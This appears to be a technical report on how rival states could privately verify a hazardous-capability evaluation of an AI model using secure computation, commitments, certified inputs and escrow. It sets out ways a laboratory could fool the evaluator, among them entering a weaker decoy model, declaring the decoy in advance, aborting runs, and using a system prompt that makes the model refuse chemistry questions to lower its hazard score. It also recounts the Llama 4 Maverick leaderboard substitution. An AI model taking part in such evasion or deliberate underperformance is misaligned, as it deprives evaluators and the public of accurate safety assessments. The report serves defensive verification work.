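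XOR fails this test. With two parties, the result is 1 if their bits differ and 0 if they match. A party that declares the opposite of its true bit always makes the centre announce the wrong result. That party can flip the announced result to get the correct one, while the other party believes the wrong one. Shoham and Tennenholtz call such a function reversible.

AND, whose result is 1 only if both bits are 1, fails for a different reason. A party holding 1 should be honest, because if it declared 0, the centre would announce 0 whatever the other party's bit, and it would learn nothing. A party holding 0 already knows that the true result is 0, so it can safely declare 1. If the other party holds 1, the centre will then announce 1 and mislead that party. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a function dominated if one party's input can settle the result in this way. Brânzei, Orlandi and Yang (2018),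 in *Sharing information with competitors*, call the party holding 0 a dictator, with nothing to gain from an honest computation.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that a function of bits is non-cooperatively computable exactly when it is neither reversible nor dominated. The majority of three bits meets this condition. If a party holding 0 declares 1 and the other two bits are 0 and 1, the centre announces 1 although the true majority is 0. If the other two bits are both 1, the centre also announces 1, which is correct. The party cannot tell these cases apart, so by lying it risks not learning the true majority, which is what it wants most.

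With only two parties, every function that depends on both bits fails, because it is either dominated or reversible. If either bit the first party can declare makes the result constant, the function is dominated. Otherwise, for each bit the first party can declare, the result is either the second party's bit or its opposite. The result must be the second party's bit in one case and its opposite in the other, or the first party's bit would not matter, so the function is reversible. An evaluation also has two parties, but their inputs are much longer than one bit, so the theorem does not cover it directly.

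Halpern and Teague show that, with these preferences, no protocol with a known limit on its running time can replace the trusted centre for any non-constant function. Nobody has a reason to send the last message, so nobody has a reason to send the one before it, and so on back to the start. Protocols of random length avoid this problem for the functions that Shoham and Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

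### An owner that wants to pass

All of this assumes that the parties mainly want the correct answer. A biologist does, but the laboratory wants the answer "below", which it gets whenever the model it enters scores 50 or less. As long as $M_{30}$ never outscores $M_{80}$, entering $M_{30}$ is at least as good for the laboratory on every possible test and better on many. The majority function kept parties honest because lying risked leaving them with the wrong answer, but that risk does not deter the laboratory.

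In *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, McGrew, Porter and Shoham add two motives, the wish to keep one's own input private and the wish to discover the inputs of others, which they call voyeurism. They analyze all 24 rankings of the four motives. If parties care more about keeping the others from the correct answer than about learning it themselves, no function is non-cooperatively computable. A laboratory using $M_{80}$ is close to this case because it needs the evaluator to be wrong. The match is not exact, because a laboratory that had only $M_{30}$ would be happy for the evaluator to know the truth.

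Parties that put voyeurism first declare whichever input they expect to reveal the most, so they are truthful only if every input would reveal equally much. An evaluator whose real interest is in the weights is such a party. In *Circuit-Free General-Purpose Multi-Party Computation via Co-Utile Unlinkable Outsourcing* (2021), whether rational parties in general give truthful input likewise depends on the particular computation.

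### Penalties and later evidence

The natural reply is to punish owners who lie. Let $G$ be what the owner gains from a false pass, $P$ the penalty, and $q$ the probability that someone later proves the substitution. If proof also cancels the gain, the penalty deters the owner when

$$qP > (1 - q)G, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1-q}{q}\,G.$$

The penalty only has to exceed the gain when $q$ is one half, but it has to be more than nine times the gain when $q$ is one tenth. When $q$ is zero, no penalty is large enough, and the run alone provides no proof. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) uses payments to make cheating during a secure computation irrational. The scheme does not cover false inputs, which it cannot in general detect, and assumes that the parties tell the truth.

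Shoham and Tennenholtz show that if the parties' bits are independent, a tiny payment for declaring 0 is enough to make them declare truthfully when computing AND. A party holding 0 would lose the payment by lying. A party holding 1 could earn it by lying, but would give up the answer, which is worth more to it. No payment ensures truthful declarations for XOR. If one declaration pays better on average, everyone makes it and works out the true result afterwards, and if both pay the same, a party loses no money by lying.

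When the bits are correlated, payments can make parties truthful for every function. Suppose two parties' bits match 80 per cent of the time, and let the cost of reaching a wrong conclusion be 1. The centre pays nothing to a party that declares 0. A party that declares 1 receives 1 if the other also declares 1 and pays 4 if the other declares 0, with a tiny bonus either way. A party that holds 1 and declares it expects $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0$ plus the bonus. A party that holds 0 but declares 1 expects $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 4 = -3$ plus the bonus. The scheme relies on the other party's bit being evidence about what the liar holds, and an evaluator's questions are not evidence about which model a laboratory uses.

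The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Brânzei and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume honest inputs if an authority has signed them, or if others can check them later and punish a liar in court or in future dealings. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (Agrawal, Gascón and colleagues, 2021) relies on the threat to a party's reputation, but in its setting the party has already committed to its input, so the input it uses can be compared with that commitment.

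Another possible source is the model's behaviour in use. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider has secretly replaced the model behind a paid service. When the main substitute was used for 10 per cent of the service, the test detected it between 33 and 100 per cent of the time with a sample size of 200, depending on the models and the test panel. If $q$ were 0.33, the penalty would have to be about twice the gain. Ordinary test scores can stay the same after a replacement. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a service that claimed to run Qwen3-8B scored 100 per cent on a standard evaluation both before and after the older Qwen2.5-7B replaced it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. All these tests need outputs from the model in use, and a laboratory that runs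 $M_{80}$ only for its own government may never provide any.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 a public dispute arose over a model whose tested version differed from the one its developer released. LMArena ranks models by users' votes on which of two anonymous answers to the same prompt is better. On 5 April Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised an LMArena score of 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second.

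Three days later LMArena said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as LMArena expected developers to. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the released version to the ranking. In the published comparisons, the experimental version tended to give longer, more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also cautioned that the gaps between scores were often marginal.

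Meta had partly disclosed the substitution. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental", but that Meta had not said the results did not apply to the downloadable model. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand.

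Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Meta's competitor Cohere, counted 27 private variants of Meta's models on the site in the month before the release. They also found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the one a developer offered to the public.

Meta wanted a high score and an owner facing a test of hazardous capability wants a low one, but in both cases the model tested is not the one people go on to use. Meta's discrepancy was discovered within days because Maverick's weights were public and LMArena could test them, but an evaluator of a secret model has no released copy to test.

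## Commitments that bind the computation to an earlier declaration

An evaluator that has no released copy of a model can still ask the laboratory that owns it to publish a commitment to the model in advance. If the laboratory does so in January, the evaluator can require the model it tests in June to match that commitment.

Cryptographers also use the phrase "input commitment" for something that happens inside a single run, and that kind gives the evaluator no such protection.

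### Commitments made during a run

In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published a general method, which cryptographers call a compiler, for turning a protocol secure against semi-honest parties into one secure against malicious parties. *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* (Naor and Nissim, 2001) divides the method into three parts. Each party first commits to its input. The parties then generate their random bits together, so that nobody can pick convenient ones. Finally, they run the original protocol, and with every message the sender proves in zero knowledge that the message is consistent with its committed input and random bits.

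*(Unconditional) Secure Multiparty Computation with Man-in-the-middle Attacks* (2010) sets two requirements for the first part, the commitment phase. No party can change its committed value after the phase ends, however it behaves, and a dishonest party cannot commit to a value that depends on an honest party's value. The second requirement is the independence of inputs that stopped the dishonest bidder. Lindell and Pinkas (2007), in *An efficient protocol for secure two-party computation*, considered the compiler impractical because it needs general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, and obtained malicious security by checking copies of the circuit and inputs instead.

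Neither approach restricts what a party commits to, so the laboratory can still enter $M_{30}$ in June. But the compiler does not require a new commitment, so the parties could demand proofs about the value that the laboratory published in January.

### A function that checks the declaration

Let $c = \mathrm{Com}(M; r)$ be the published commitment, which the owner computes from its model $M$ and a random string $r$. The simplest version, which Agrawal and colleagues use as their baseline, is $\mathrm{Com}(M; r) = h(M \,\|\, r)$, where $h$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. Without the random string, the commitment would not be hiding, because anyone who suspected the laboratory of using a particular downloadable model could hash that model and compare the result with $c$.

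The parties then replace the agreed function $f$ with

$$f_c\big((M, r), T\big) = \begin{cases} f(M, T) & \text{if } \mathrm{Com}(M; r) = c \\ \text{error} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Both sides know $c$, and the owner's private input is now the pair $(M, r)$. If the laboratory declared $M_{80}$ in January and enters $M_{80}$ in June, the output is "above". If it enters $M_{30}$ instead, the output is "error" no matter which string it supplies for $r$.

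The laboratory now has a reason to abort. It could enter $M_{80}$, be the first to learn that the verdict is "above", and stop the evaluator from receiving it. The two states would have to agree beforehand that an error or an abort counts as a failed test, perhaps after one or two repeats to allow for a corrupted file or a broken connection. A repeat is fairly safe if both sides must use the same inputs again. Jarecki and Shmatikov (2007) point out in *Efficient Two-Party Secure Computation on Committed Inputs* that without that requirement, if the parties rerun an ordinary oblivious transfer after a network failure, a cheating receiver can ask for the other value and end up with both.

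### Why a substitution would now break the commitment

We can show that the check works by turning any successful substitution into an attack on the commitment.

Suppose an owner computes $c$ from $M$ and $r$ and later, with probability $\delta$, gets the evaluator to accept a verdict on some other model. We build an algorithm that runs this owner's program as a subroutine.

1. The algorithm runs the program until it publishes $c$, and records $M$ and $r$.
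2. It then takes the evaluator's place in the secure computation and uses the simulator from the security proof to extract the owner's effective input, $(M', r')$.
3. If $M' \neq M$ and the output is a verdict, the algorithm returns $(M, r)$ and $(M', r')$.

In the ideal execution, the trusted party returns a verdict only if $\mathrm{Com}(M'; r') = c$. The algorithm has therefore opened one commitment to two different models. By malicious security, the real and ideal runs differ only negligibly, so the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $\delta$ minus a negligible amount. Binding means that no efficient algorithm can do this with more than negligible probability, so $\delta$ is negligible.

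The same reasoning covers an owner who tries to publish a value without having settled on a model. We run the owner's program up to the declaration, then continue it twice from that point with different tests. If it could enter a different model in each continuation, extracting both inputs would again give two openings of $c$.

The owner may learn a lot between January and June. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this in their ideal execution, where the owner commits first and then receives a sample of outside information. Their guarantee must hold whatever that information is.

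The declaration removes two of the three premises behind the impossibility proof. The evaluator now starts with data tied to the real model, because it holds $c$. The function also no longer accepts every well-formed input. A laboratory that declared $M_{80}$ can still run the honest program on $M_{30}$, but it gets an error, whereas an honest owner of $M_{30}$ would have declared a different value and would get a verdict.

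This protection is weaker in one respect than the impossibility result, which applies even if the evaluator has unlimited computing power. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights is one of $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible files, but a 32-byte commitment has only $2^{256}$ possible values. Many other models therefore open to the same $c$, and the evaluator relies on nobody being able to find one. For a sound 256-bit hash function, the best general attack needs around $2^{128}$ attempts, far more than anyone can carry out.

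Naor and Nissim point out that with such short commitments, a proof that a suitable opening *exists* may be worthless, since one might exist for any message the sender chooses. The sender therefore has to prove that it *knows* an opening. In $f_c$ this happens automatically, because the owner has to enter $r$ along with the model.

### The cost of hashing the weights

The most direct way to enforce the check is to compute the hash inside the secure computation. Garbled-circuit protocols represent the computation as logic gates, and the AND gates account for most of the computation and communication.

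Archer, Arribas Abril and colleagues (2018), in *'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, provide a circuit for SHA-256, a widely used hash function, that needs 22,573 AND gates for each 512-bit block of the file. For a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, the calculation is

$$7 \times 10^9 \times 16 = 1.12 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits}, \qquad \frac{1.12 \times 10^{11}}{512} \approx 2.19 \times 10^{8} \text{ blocks},$$

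$$2.19 \times 10^{8} \times 22{,}573 \approx 4.9 \times 10^{12} \text{ AND gates}.$$

That is nearly five trillion gates, or about 44 per bit of the model. Other hash functions need fewer, and the table shows their counts for the same model, based on Agrawal and colleagues' figures.

| Method | AND gates per bit | AND gates for seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 44 | 4.9 trillion |
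| SHA3-256 | 35 | 3.9 trillion |
| LowMCHash-256 | 14 | 1.6 trillion |
| Minimum for any ordinary hash | about 1 | 112 billion |
| Agrawal and colleagues' indexed hash | about 0.5 | 56 billion |

LowMCHash-256 is designed for secure computation, but it is newer than the others, and researchers have found attacks on the cipher it builds on. The minimum in the fourth row comes from a proof by Agrawal and colleagues that a collision-resistant hash with $n$ input bits and $m$ output bits needs at least $n - m$ AND gates or similar non-linear gates. An ordinary hash therefore can't use much less than one such gate per input bit.

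They also estimated that two cloud servers would take 35,500 seconds to check a SHA-3 hash of about a billion bits. A model with seven billion weights is 104 times as large, so at the same rate the check would take about 43 days. Rajore and colleagues' private test of a model that size took under 18 hours for all 5,153 samples. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in hardware and in the protection they offer, but hashing the model this way would clearly take much longer than testing it. The check is done once per run, however many questions the parties ask.

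### Checking parities instead

Agrawal and colleagues' indexed hash avoids most of this work by letting the evaluator secretly choose which check to make. It cuts the model into blocks and reduces each block to a single bit before hashing.

The simplest version uses a secret mask. Suppose a block is 1011 and the mask is 0110. The mask selects the two middle bits, 0 and 1, whose XOR is 1. If the owner changes the block to 1001, the middle bits become 0 and 0, their XOR is 0, and the check fails. The mask 1001 would have missed this change because it selects only the outer bits. Exactly half of all possible masks expose any given change to a block. The recommended version reduces blocks of up to 1,024 bits to one bit each, so the compute-intensive hash processes only about a thousandth of the model.

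When the owner declares its model, it cannot know which mask the evaluator will pick, so it publishes a hash for every mask on an agreed list. With the recommended settings, the list has 34,080 entries and takes up 1.09 megabytes. In the later run, the evaluator secretly picks one entry, and the protocol computes the corresponding hash of the model the owner enters. The evaluator then compares this hash with the published one. Checking a billion bits took 591 seconds, and at that rate a model with seven billion weights would take about 17 hours.

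The saving makes detection less certain. With these settings, the check catches a substituted model with probability at least $3/8$ if the owner prepared the list honestly. A dishonest owner could fill half the list with hashes of $M_{80}$ and half with hashes of $M_{30}$, so that either model had a good chance of passing. The guaranteed probability then falls to $3/16$, and a penalty would have to be more than four times the gain to deter cheating. The owner can also enter an undeclared model, collect its own output and abort before the evaluator has proof of cheating. Agrawal and colleagues suggest preventing this by withholding the owner's output until the evaluator has finished checking.

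Rival states would want a better chance of catching a substitution. Agrawal and colleagues describe a method that encodes the model with an error-detecting code, so that a change in one place shows up in many, and then checks several indices at once. This makes the chance of missing a substitution negligible. For very large inputs, the method uses close to half an AND gate per bit. They had not tested this version, but expected it to outperform ordinary hashing at a billion bits, though not at a million.

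Many protocols for neural networks work with whole numbers rather than bits, and a related check suits them better. For an index $i$ and a block of numbers $y_1, \dots, y_b$, the digest is

$$d(i, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{b/2} \big(i^{2j-1} + y_{2j-1}\big)\big(i^{2j} + y_{2j}\big).$$

The digests of two different blocks differ by a polynomial in $i$ of degree at most $b$, so they match for at most $b$ values of $i$. With blocks of 1,024 numbers and 34,080 indices, a substituted model would escape detection about 3 per cent of the time if the owner had prepared the list honestly. The check needs about one multiplication for every two weights, while a language model performs roughly one per weight for each word fragment it processes, so the check would add little computation to the test.

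### Protocols that compute on committed inputs

Jarecki and Shmatikov avoid recomputing a hash by using commitments that the protocol can work with directly. Each commitment is an encryption whose algebraic structure allows short zero-knowledge proofs, such as a proof that an encrypted value equals one committed to earlier. The party that prepares the scrambled circuit commits to the keys for every wire and proves that it built each gate correctly. The other party obtains its keys through a committed oblivious transfer, which binds both sides to their inputs.

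This gives full malicious security, and the parties can reuse the same commitments in any number of runs. But it replaces fast secret-key operations with slow public-key ones, whose number grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. The declaration would also be much longer. If each of the 112 billion bits had its own 2,048-bit commitment, the laboratory would have to publish about 29 terabytes. Jarecki and Shmatikov also assume that a trusted third party generates the public parameters, including a large number whose factors must stay secret. Two rival states would have to generate the parameters jointly.

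Protocols based on secret sharing can link the declaration to the shares with a zero-knowledge proof. The owner splits its weights into two shares, gives one to the evaluator and commits to the other. It also proves that the two shares add up to a model that opens $c$. The owner can compute this proof on its own machines, so the parties do not have to evaluate the hash jointly, but the proof must still cover every step of the hash. The protocol must also stop the owner from altering its share afterwards. Maliciously secure protocols usually do this by attaching an authentication code to each share. Naor and Nissim show that such proofs can be very short compared with the data. They commit to a long input with a hash tree, which hashes the data in pieces, then repeatedly hashes the resulting hashes until one short value remains.

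### The same model in every run

An evaluator that splits its test into separate runs might instead settle for knowing that the owner enters the same model every time.

*Efficient Verification of Input Consistency in Server-Assisted Secure Function Evaluation*, by Kolesnikov, Kumaresan and Shikfa, uses online dating as an example. Bob's private profile says he is a doctoral student in cryptography. If he learns that Alice likes kittens, he should not be able to change his degree to veterinary medicine in the next computation.

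They add a server that prepares the scrambled circuits. For each bit of Bob's input, the server picks a random bit $b$. The key that stands for 0 ends in $b$ and the key that stands for 1 ends in the opposite bit. Alice receives the key for Bob's actual input bit $x$, and stores its last bit, which is $b \oplus x$ (the symbol $\oplus$ means XOR). In a later run the server uses a new random bit $b'$, Bob's input is $x'$, and Alice stores $b' \oplus x'$. To check for consistency, the server sends her $b \oplus b'$. Alice compares it with the XOR of her two stored bits:

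$$(b \oplus x) \oplus (b' \oplus x') = (b \oplus b') \oplus (x \oplus x').$$

The two values match exactly when $x = x'$, and Alice learns nothing else about Bob's input. She has to store one bit for every bit she may want to check, or 14 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights.

The server must follow the protocol and must not collude with either side, so rival states would need the kind of neutral party they were trying to avoid. They can get the same consistency from a declaration if every run must use the same $c$. Kolesnikov and colleagues also chose not to have anyone vouch for the first input, so a laboratory that enters $M_{30}$ in its first run and every later one passes all the consistency checks.

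### Hardware that hashes the bytes it loads

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different way to reduce the overhead. Each of two servers has a small protected module beside its graphics processor. The modules prepare the secret random data that the protocol needs and check the processors' work. The design allows for the rest of each server to be malicious. Its estimated time per query for the small language model BERT-Base is 3.83 seconds, against 43.9 seconds for a comparable protocol without the modules.

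Xue and colleagues list ten attacks, and their mechanisms stop eight of them. Input substitution is one of the other two. They classify it as behaviour that the ideal functionality permits, so the parties have to add a commitment if they want to bind the owner to a particular model. A public hash of the architecture would not be enough, because $M_{30}$ and $M_{80}$ have the same architecture.

The host's own report of a hash would not be enough either, because a dishonest host could report the hash of $M_{80}$ and then load $M_{30}$. It could also let the module hash the genuine file, then swap the memory contents before the module reads them again to start the computation. In the proposed design, the module's loader therefore freezes the incoming bytes, hashes them, and creates the shares from the same frozen bytes. If the hash does not match the commitment, the run aborts. Xue and colleagues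 also require the client or an independent authority to approve the commitment, so that the host cannot declare one of its own.

Hashing 14 gigabytes outside a secure computation takes an ordinary computer a minute or so, far less time than evaluating trillions of gates. But the parties have to trust the modules, which can see the inputs. The security proof does not cover physical attacks on the modules, and a laboratory that keeps one in its own building has ample opportunity to attempt such an attack.

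### What the declaration has to cover

Xue and colleagues specify a commitment to the canonical bytes of the weights, which means everyone agrees on one way of writing the model as a file. Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, and they can store the same numbers in a different order. Either change gives a different hash. A laboratory that declares 16-bit weights but runs an 8-bit version will get an error even if it is honest, so the parties must agree on the format before the declaration.

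A check that tolerated small differences would be risky. Agrawal and colleagues changed a single parameter in a credit-scoring model that met a fairness requirement, which made the model unfair and raised its accuracy from 62.7 to 64.3 per cent. The accuracy gain would give the owner a motive to make the change. Spot checks would rarely find such an edit. An evaluator that compared a million randomly chosen weights out of seven billion would have a one in 7,000 chance of including the changed one.

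Weights alone also do not determine how a model behaves. The same weights can give very different scores depending on several other things:

- The architecture determines which calculation uses the weights. It is normally part of the public function, but the declaration should still identify it.
- The tokenizer is the table that converts text into the numbers the model processes. With a scrambled table, a capable model reads and writes nonsense.
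- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before each question. An instruction to refuse questions about chemistry could lower a hazard score without changing a single weight.
- The decoding settings control how the software picks each word from the model's predictions and when it stops. A limit of five words per answer would ruin almost any score.

Even if the laboratory runs $M_{80}$ itself, it could fail the test by altering any of these on the day. It can commit to all of them and the weights together in a hash tree, which lets it later reveal one item, such as the tokenizer, and keep the rest secret. For a test of hazardous capability, the evaluator may prefer to choose the prompt and decoding settings itself. In Xue and colleagues' design, each run has a public description that records similar details, including the numeric encoding, the circuit and the shape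 of its data.

### When the owner declares, and how often

The owner has to publish its commitment before it knows the test. Otherwise it could commit to a model built around the questions, and the run would confirm that the tested model matches the declaration, but the result would be worthless. An evaluator can prevent this by writing its questions after it receives $c$. The evaluator could also commit to the questions before the run, so the owner knows it did not replace the agreed test with easy arithmetic.

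The date of a declaration matters only if the other side can establish it. The evaluating state can do so without outside help by keeping its own copy of $c$ from the day it arrived. If there are several evaluators, they should compare copies, because otherwise the laboratory could declare $M_{80}$ to one and $M_{30}$ to another.

Binding applies to each commitment separately, so an owner that publishes many of them can still choose which model to enter. A laboratory could declare $M_{80}$ and $M_{30}$ on the same day and, when the evaluator asks for a test, name the second as the relevant one without breaking either commitment. It could also declare many variants and enter them one after another until one passed. The evaluator cannot tell from the published values how many distinct models there are, because the random string makes two commitments to the same model look unrelated.

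The simplest rule is to require a separate declaration for each system the agreement covers and to test every declared model. If that is too expensive, the evaluator rather than the owner should choose which models to test. If one of ten declared models is dangerous, an evaluator that tests three at random has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. A laboratory that revises its model every month needs a new declaration each time, and it could describe a decoy as the latest revision. The agreement would have to require the laboratory to state in each declaration which earlier one it replaces, and from what date.

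### Escrow and later reveal

A private run gives the evaluator a one-word result about the declared model. If the owner later reveals $M$ and $r$, anyone can recompute the commitment and compare it with the value published in January. The evaluator can then repeat the June test publicly and apply tests that nobody had thought of in June.

The owner may not want to reveal anything by then, and could claim to have lost the random string. Under escrow, the owner deposits the model and the string with a custodian when it declares the model, and the custodian releases them on an agreed date or after an agreed event. A sensible event would be when openly available models have matched the declared one on every hazard in the agreement, because its weights are then worth much less to a thief. Rival states that do not trust any single custodian could use secret sharing to divide the deposit among several,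 so that none could read it alone.

Somebody has to check the deposit when the owner makes it, because an unchecked sealed file may turn out years later to contain random numbers. If the custodian can read the file, it can hash the contents and compare the result with $c$. If the file is encrypted, either the owner needs to prove in zero knowledge that the file contains an opening of $c$, or the custodian needs protected hardware that can decrypt the file and hash the contents.

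A reveal can also expose a substitution if the evaluator has kept some of the answers that the laboratory's system gave in actual use. The evaluator can give the revealed model the same prompts, with the same settings and random choices, and check whether the answers match. This requires software that produces identical outputs on repeated runs, which developers have to arrange deliberately because small differences in rounding between machines can change a word. The prospect of a reveal raises $q$, the probability in the earlier penalty calculation that someone eventually proves the substitution. If the evaluator has no record of the system's answers, $q$ stays close to zero, and the reveal shows only that the laboratory owned the model it declared.

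### Declaring the decoy

All these methods tie the model in the June run to the one the laboratory declared in January. Suppose the laboratory uses $M_{80}$ but planned ahead and declared $M_{30}$. In June it enters $M_{30}$ with the correct random string, the commitment opens, and both sides receive "below". $M_{30}$ also passes every consistency check with other runs, and the custodian holds a correct copy of it.

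The impossibility proof applies to this plan almost unchanged. We can treat the declaration as the first message of a longer protocol that starts in January. A laboratory that uses $M_{80}$ but declares $M_{30}$ computes this message and all later ones exactly as an honest owner of $M_{30}$ would, so the evaluator still cannot tell the two apart.

The declaration does make the plan harder to carry out. The laboratory has to choose its decoy months before the test, possibly without knowing which capabilities the evaluator will examine, and it cannot switch to another decoy once it finds out. If the agreement restricts what a state may do with undeclared models, the laboratory also has to hide its use of $M_{80}$ for as long as the agreement lasts. To catch the laboratory, the evaluator needs evidence about which model it trained and runs, and the commitment does not provide that evidence.

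## Inputs certified by an outside authority or checked against a rule

A certified input carries a digital signature from a party outside the computation, and the protocol checks that signature. An evaluator that cannot find out which model a laboratory uses could rely on an inspector who can. Suppose the inspector has seen the laboratory's machines running $M_{80}$ and has signed that model. The two states could then agree on a protocol that returns an error for any model without the inspector's signature.

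The states could instead agree on a rule called an input predicate, a yes-or-no condition that the protocol checks on a private input before computing with it. The condition might be that the file contains seven billion numbers, or that the model scores at least 70 on a public benchmark. No one outside the computation has to take part.

A protocol can check a signature, which shows who vouched for the data, or a predicate, which tests the data's form. A valid signature is also a condition on the input, but whether it exists depends on what the inspector did before the run, whereas a property such as file length depends only on the file. Both checks make the protocol reject some well-formed models, which removes one premise of the impossibility proof. Only the signature can also link the input to the model in use, and only if the inspector knew which model that was.

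### Checking a signature in private

The laboratory cannot show its signed weights to the evaluator, so the protocol has to check the signature on data that only the laboratory can read. The obvious method is to add this check to the function the parties compute.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a circuit for verifying an RSA signature needs over 40 million gates with a 1,024-bit key and several times as many with longer keys. A protocol that scrambles 40 copies of the circuit repeats that work 40 times. Malozemoff, using the same source for circuit sizes, gives a figure of more than 100 billion gates. The two figures probably differ because they assume different exponents. Verifying an RSA signature means raising a number to a public exponent, which is usually small, while making one means raising a number to a secret exponent about as long as the key. Zhang and colleagues estimate that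 making an RSA-1024 signature takes over 40 billion gates, so Malozemoff's figure appears to be for making a signature with a longer key.

An RSA signature covers a hash of the file, so the circuit has to hash the model's weights as well as check the signature. With SHA-256 and seven billion weights, the hashing takes 4.9 trillion gates, over 120,000 times the 40 million for the signature check.

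### A certificate made for scrambled circuits

Zhang and colleagues found a way to avoid both calculations. Their method is meant for cases such as a clinic that sequences a patient's genome and certifies the result for later use in a two-party computation. The authority prepares the random strings from which the data's owner will make the keys for its scrambled circuits, rather than signing the data directly. The method can also be applied to a model.

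1. For each bit $i$ of the model, the authority picks two random strings, $s_i^0$ and $s_i^1$, to stand for 0 and 1. The certificate lists both, with the string for the model's actual bit first. A reader sees two random strings and cannot tell which value comes first.
2. For each scrambled circuit $j$, the authority generates two more strings per bit, $t_{i,j}^0$ and $t_{i,j}^1$, and gives the laboratory the seed that produces them. The circuit's key for the value $b$ is $h_1\big(s_i^b \oplus h_2(t_{i,j}^b)\big)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are hash functions.
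3. The authority computes checksums of each circuit's keys, encrypts them and signs the whole certificate once.
4. During the run, the evaluator verifies this signature and chooses some circuits to open. The laboratory reveals the keys in those circuits and lets the evaluator decrypt the checksums and compare.
5. For every other circuit, the laboratory sends the $t$ string that matches each of its bits. The evaluator combines it with the first string in the certified pair, which gives the key it needs to run the circuit.

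The laboratory cannot change a bit in step 5, because the evaluator always uses the first string. It could try to build a circuit in which the key for 1 means 0, but the checksums would expose this in any circuit the evaluator opened. One checksum covers all the keys for 0, another covers all the keys for 1, and a third covers both keys of each bit together. Swapping the two keys of a single bit changes the first two checksums but not the third.

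The evaluator verifies one ordinary signature, outside the circuit. The remaining extra work is fast hash and secret-key operations, whose number grows as $O(n\rho)$ for an input of $n$ bits and $\rho$ scrambled circuits. That is little work for a genome test but still a lot for a model. For a model of 112 billion bits and 40 circuits, the authority has to generate $2n\rho$, or about nine trillion, of the $t$ strings. The certificate would be about 3.6 terabytes if each $s$ string had 128 bits.

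The authority must also decide in advance how many runs the certificate will cover, because each run needs new $t$ strings. For $k$ runs, its work grows to $O(n\rho k)$, so ten evaluations of the same model would take about 90 trillion strings. It must know every bit of the model to put the strings in the right order.

This construction certifies the input of the party that prepares the circuits. Zhang and colleagues build on earlier work by Blanton and Bayatbabolghani that certifies the other party's input. In that earlier work, the other party proves in zero knowledge that the bits it enters into each oblivious transfer match signed values. If the laboratory prepared the circuits, an evaluator could use that method to show that its questions came from a test both states had approved.

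### Spreading a proof over several computers

Protocols based on secret sharing can verify the signature outside the computation, but they must link the signed data to the shares. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) does this by having the computers that hold the shares jointly prove that the shares add up to signed data.

They use two signature schemes, BBS+ and PS, that sign numbers directly instead of signing a hash. In PS, the authority's secret key consists of numbers $x, y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, and its signature on the numbers $m_1, \dots, m_\ell$ is a pair $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ with

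$$\sigma_2 = \sigma_1^{\,x + m_1 y_1 + \cdots + m_\ell y_\ell}.$$

The signed numbers appear in the exponent. The owner disguises the signature with random factors so that it reveals nothing, then proves that it is valid by proving knowledge of certain secret exponents.

Suppose the secret is a single exponent $w$, where everyone knows $g$ and $P = g^w$ but only the owner knows $w$. In the standard proof, the owner picks a random $r$ and sends $A = g^r$. The verifier replies with a random number $c$, and the owner answers with $z = r + cw$. The verifier accepts if $g^z = A P^c$. The random $r$ hides $w$, and someone who doesn't know $w$ can answer correctly for at most a tiny fraction of the possible values of $c$.

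Dutta and colleagues distribute this proof among the computers.

1. The owner splits $w$ into shares $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that add up to $w$ and sends one to each computer. These are the same shares that the computers will later use to evaluate the agreed function.
2. Computer $i$ picks its own random $r_i$ and publishes $A_i = g^{r_i}$.
3. After receiving $c$, it publishes $z_i = r_i + c w_i$.
4. Everyone checks that $g^{z_1 + \cdots + z_n} = A_1 \cdots A_n P^c$.

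The check works because the exponents on both sides add up to the same total. But a single computer can make it fail by publishing a wrong $z_i$, which would make an honest owner appear to have entered unsigned data.

To prevent this, Dutta and colleagues use shares with some redundancy. Suppose the secret is 5 and the owner draws a straight line that has height 5 at position 0 and rises by 2 at each step. Four computers receive the heights at positions 1 to 4, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. If the third computer reports 12 instead of 11, the other three points lie on one line and its point does not, so everyone can see which report to discard. The proof adds and scales shares, which leaves an error in the same position. The method can therefore find the faulty contributions and complete the proof without them, provided there are few enough.

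With three computers, the heights 7, 9 and 12 do not lie on a line, but nobody can tell which one is wrong. With two computers, any pair of heights lies on some line, so an error goes undetected. The method assumes an honest majority because, if two of three computers are honest, their two points determine the line and hence the owner's input. When two rival states evaluate a model without helpers, the evaluator holds only one point, which fits every possible model. The laboratory could therefore take part honestly in the proof for a signed $M_{80}$ and then change its share before the computation began.

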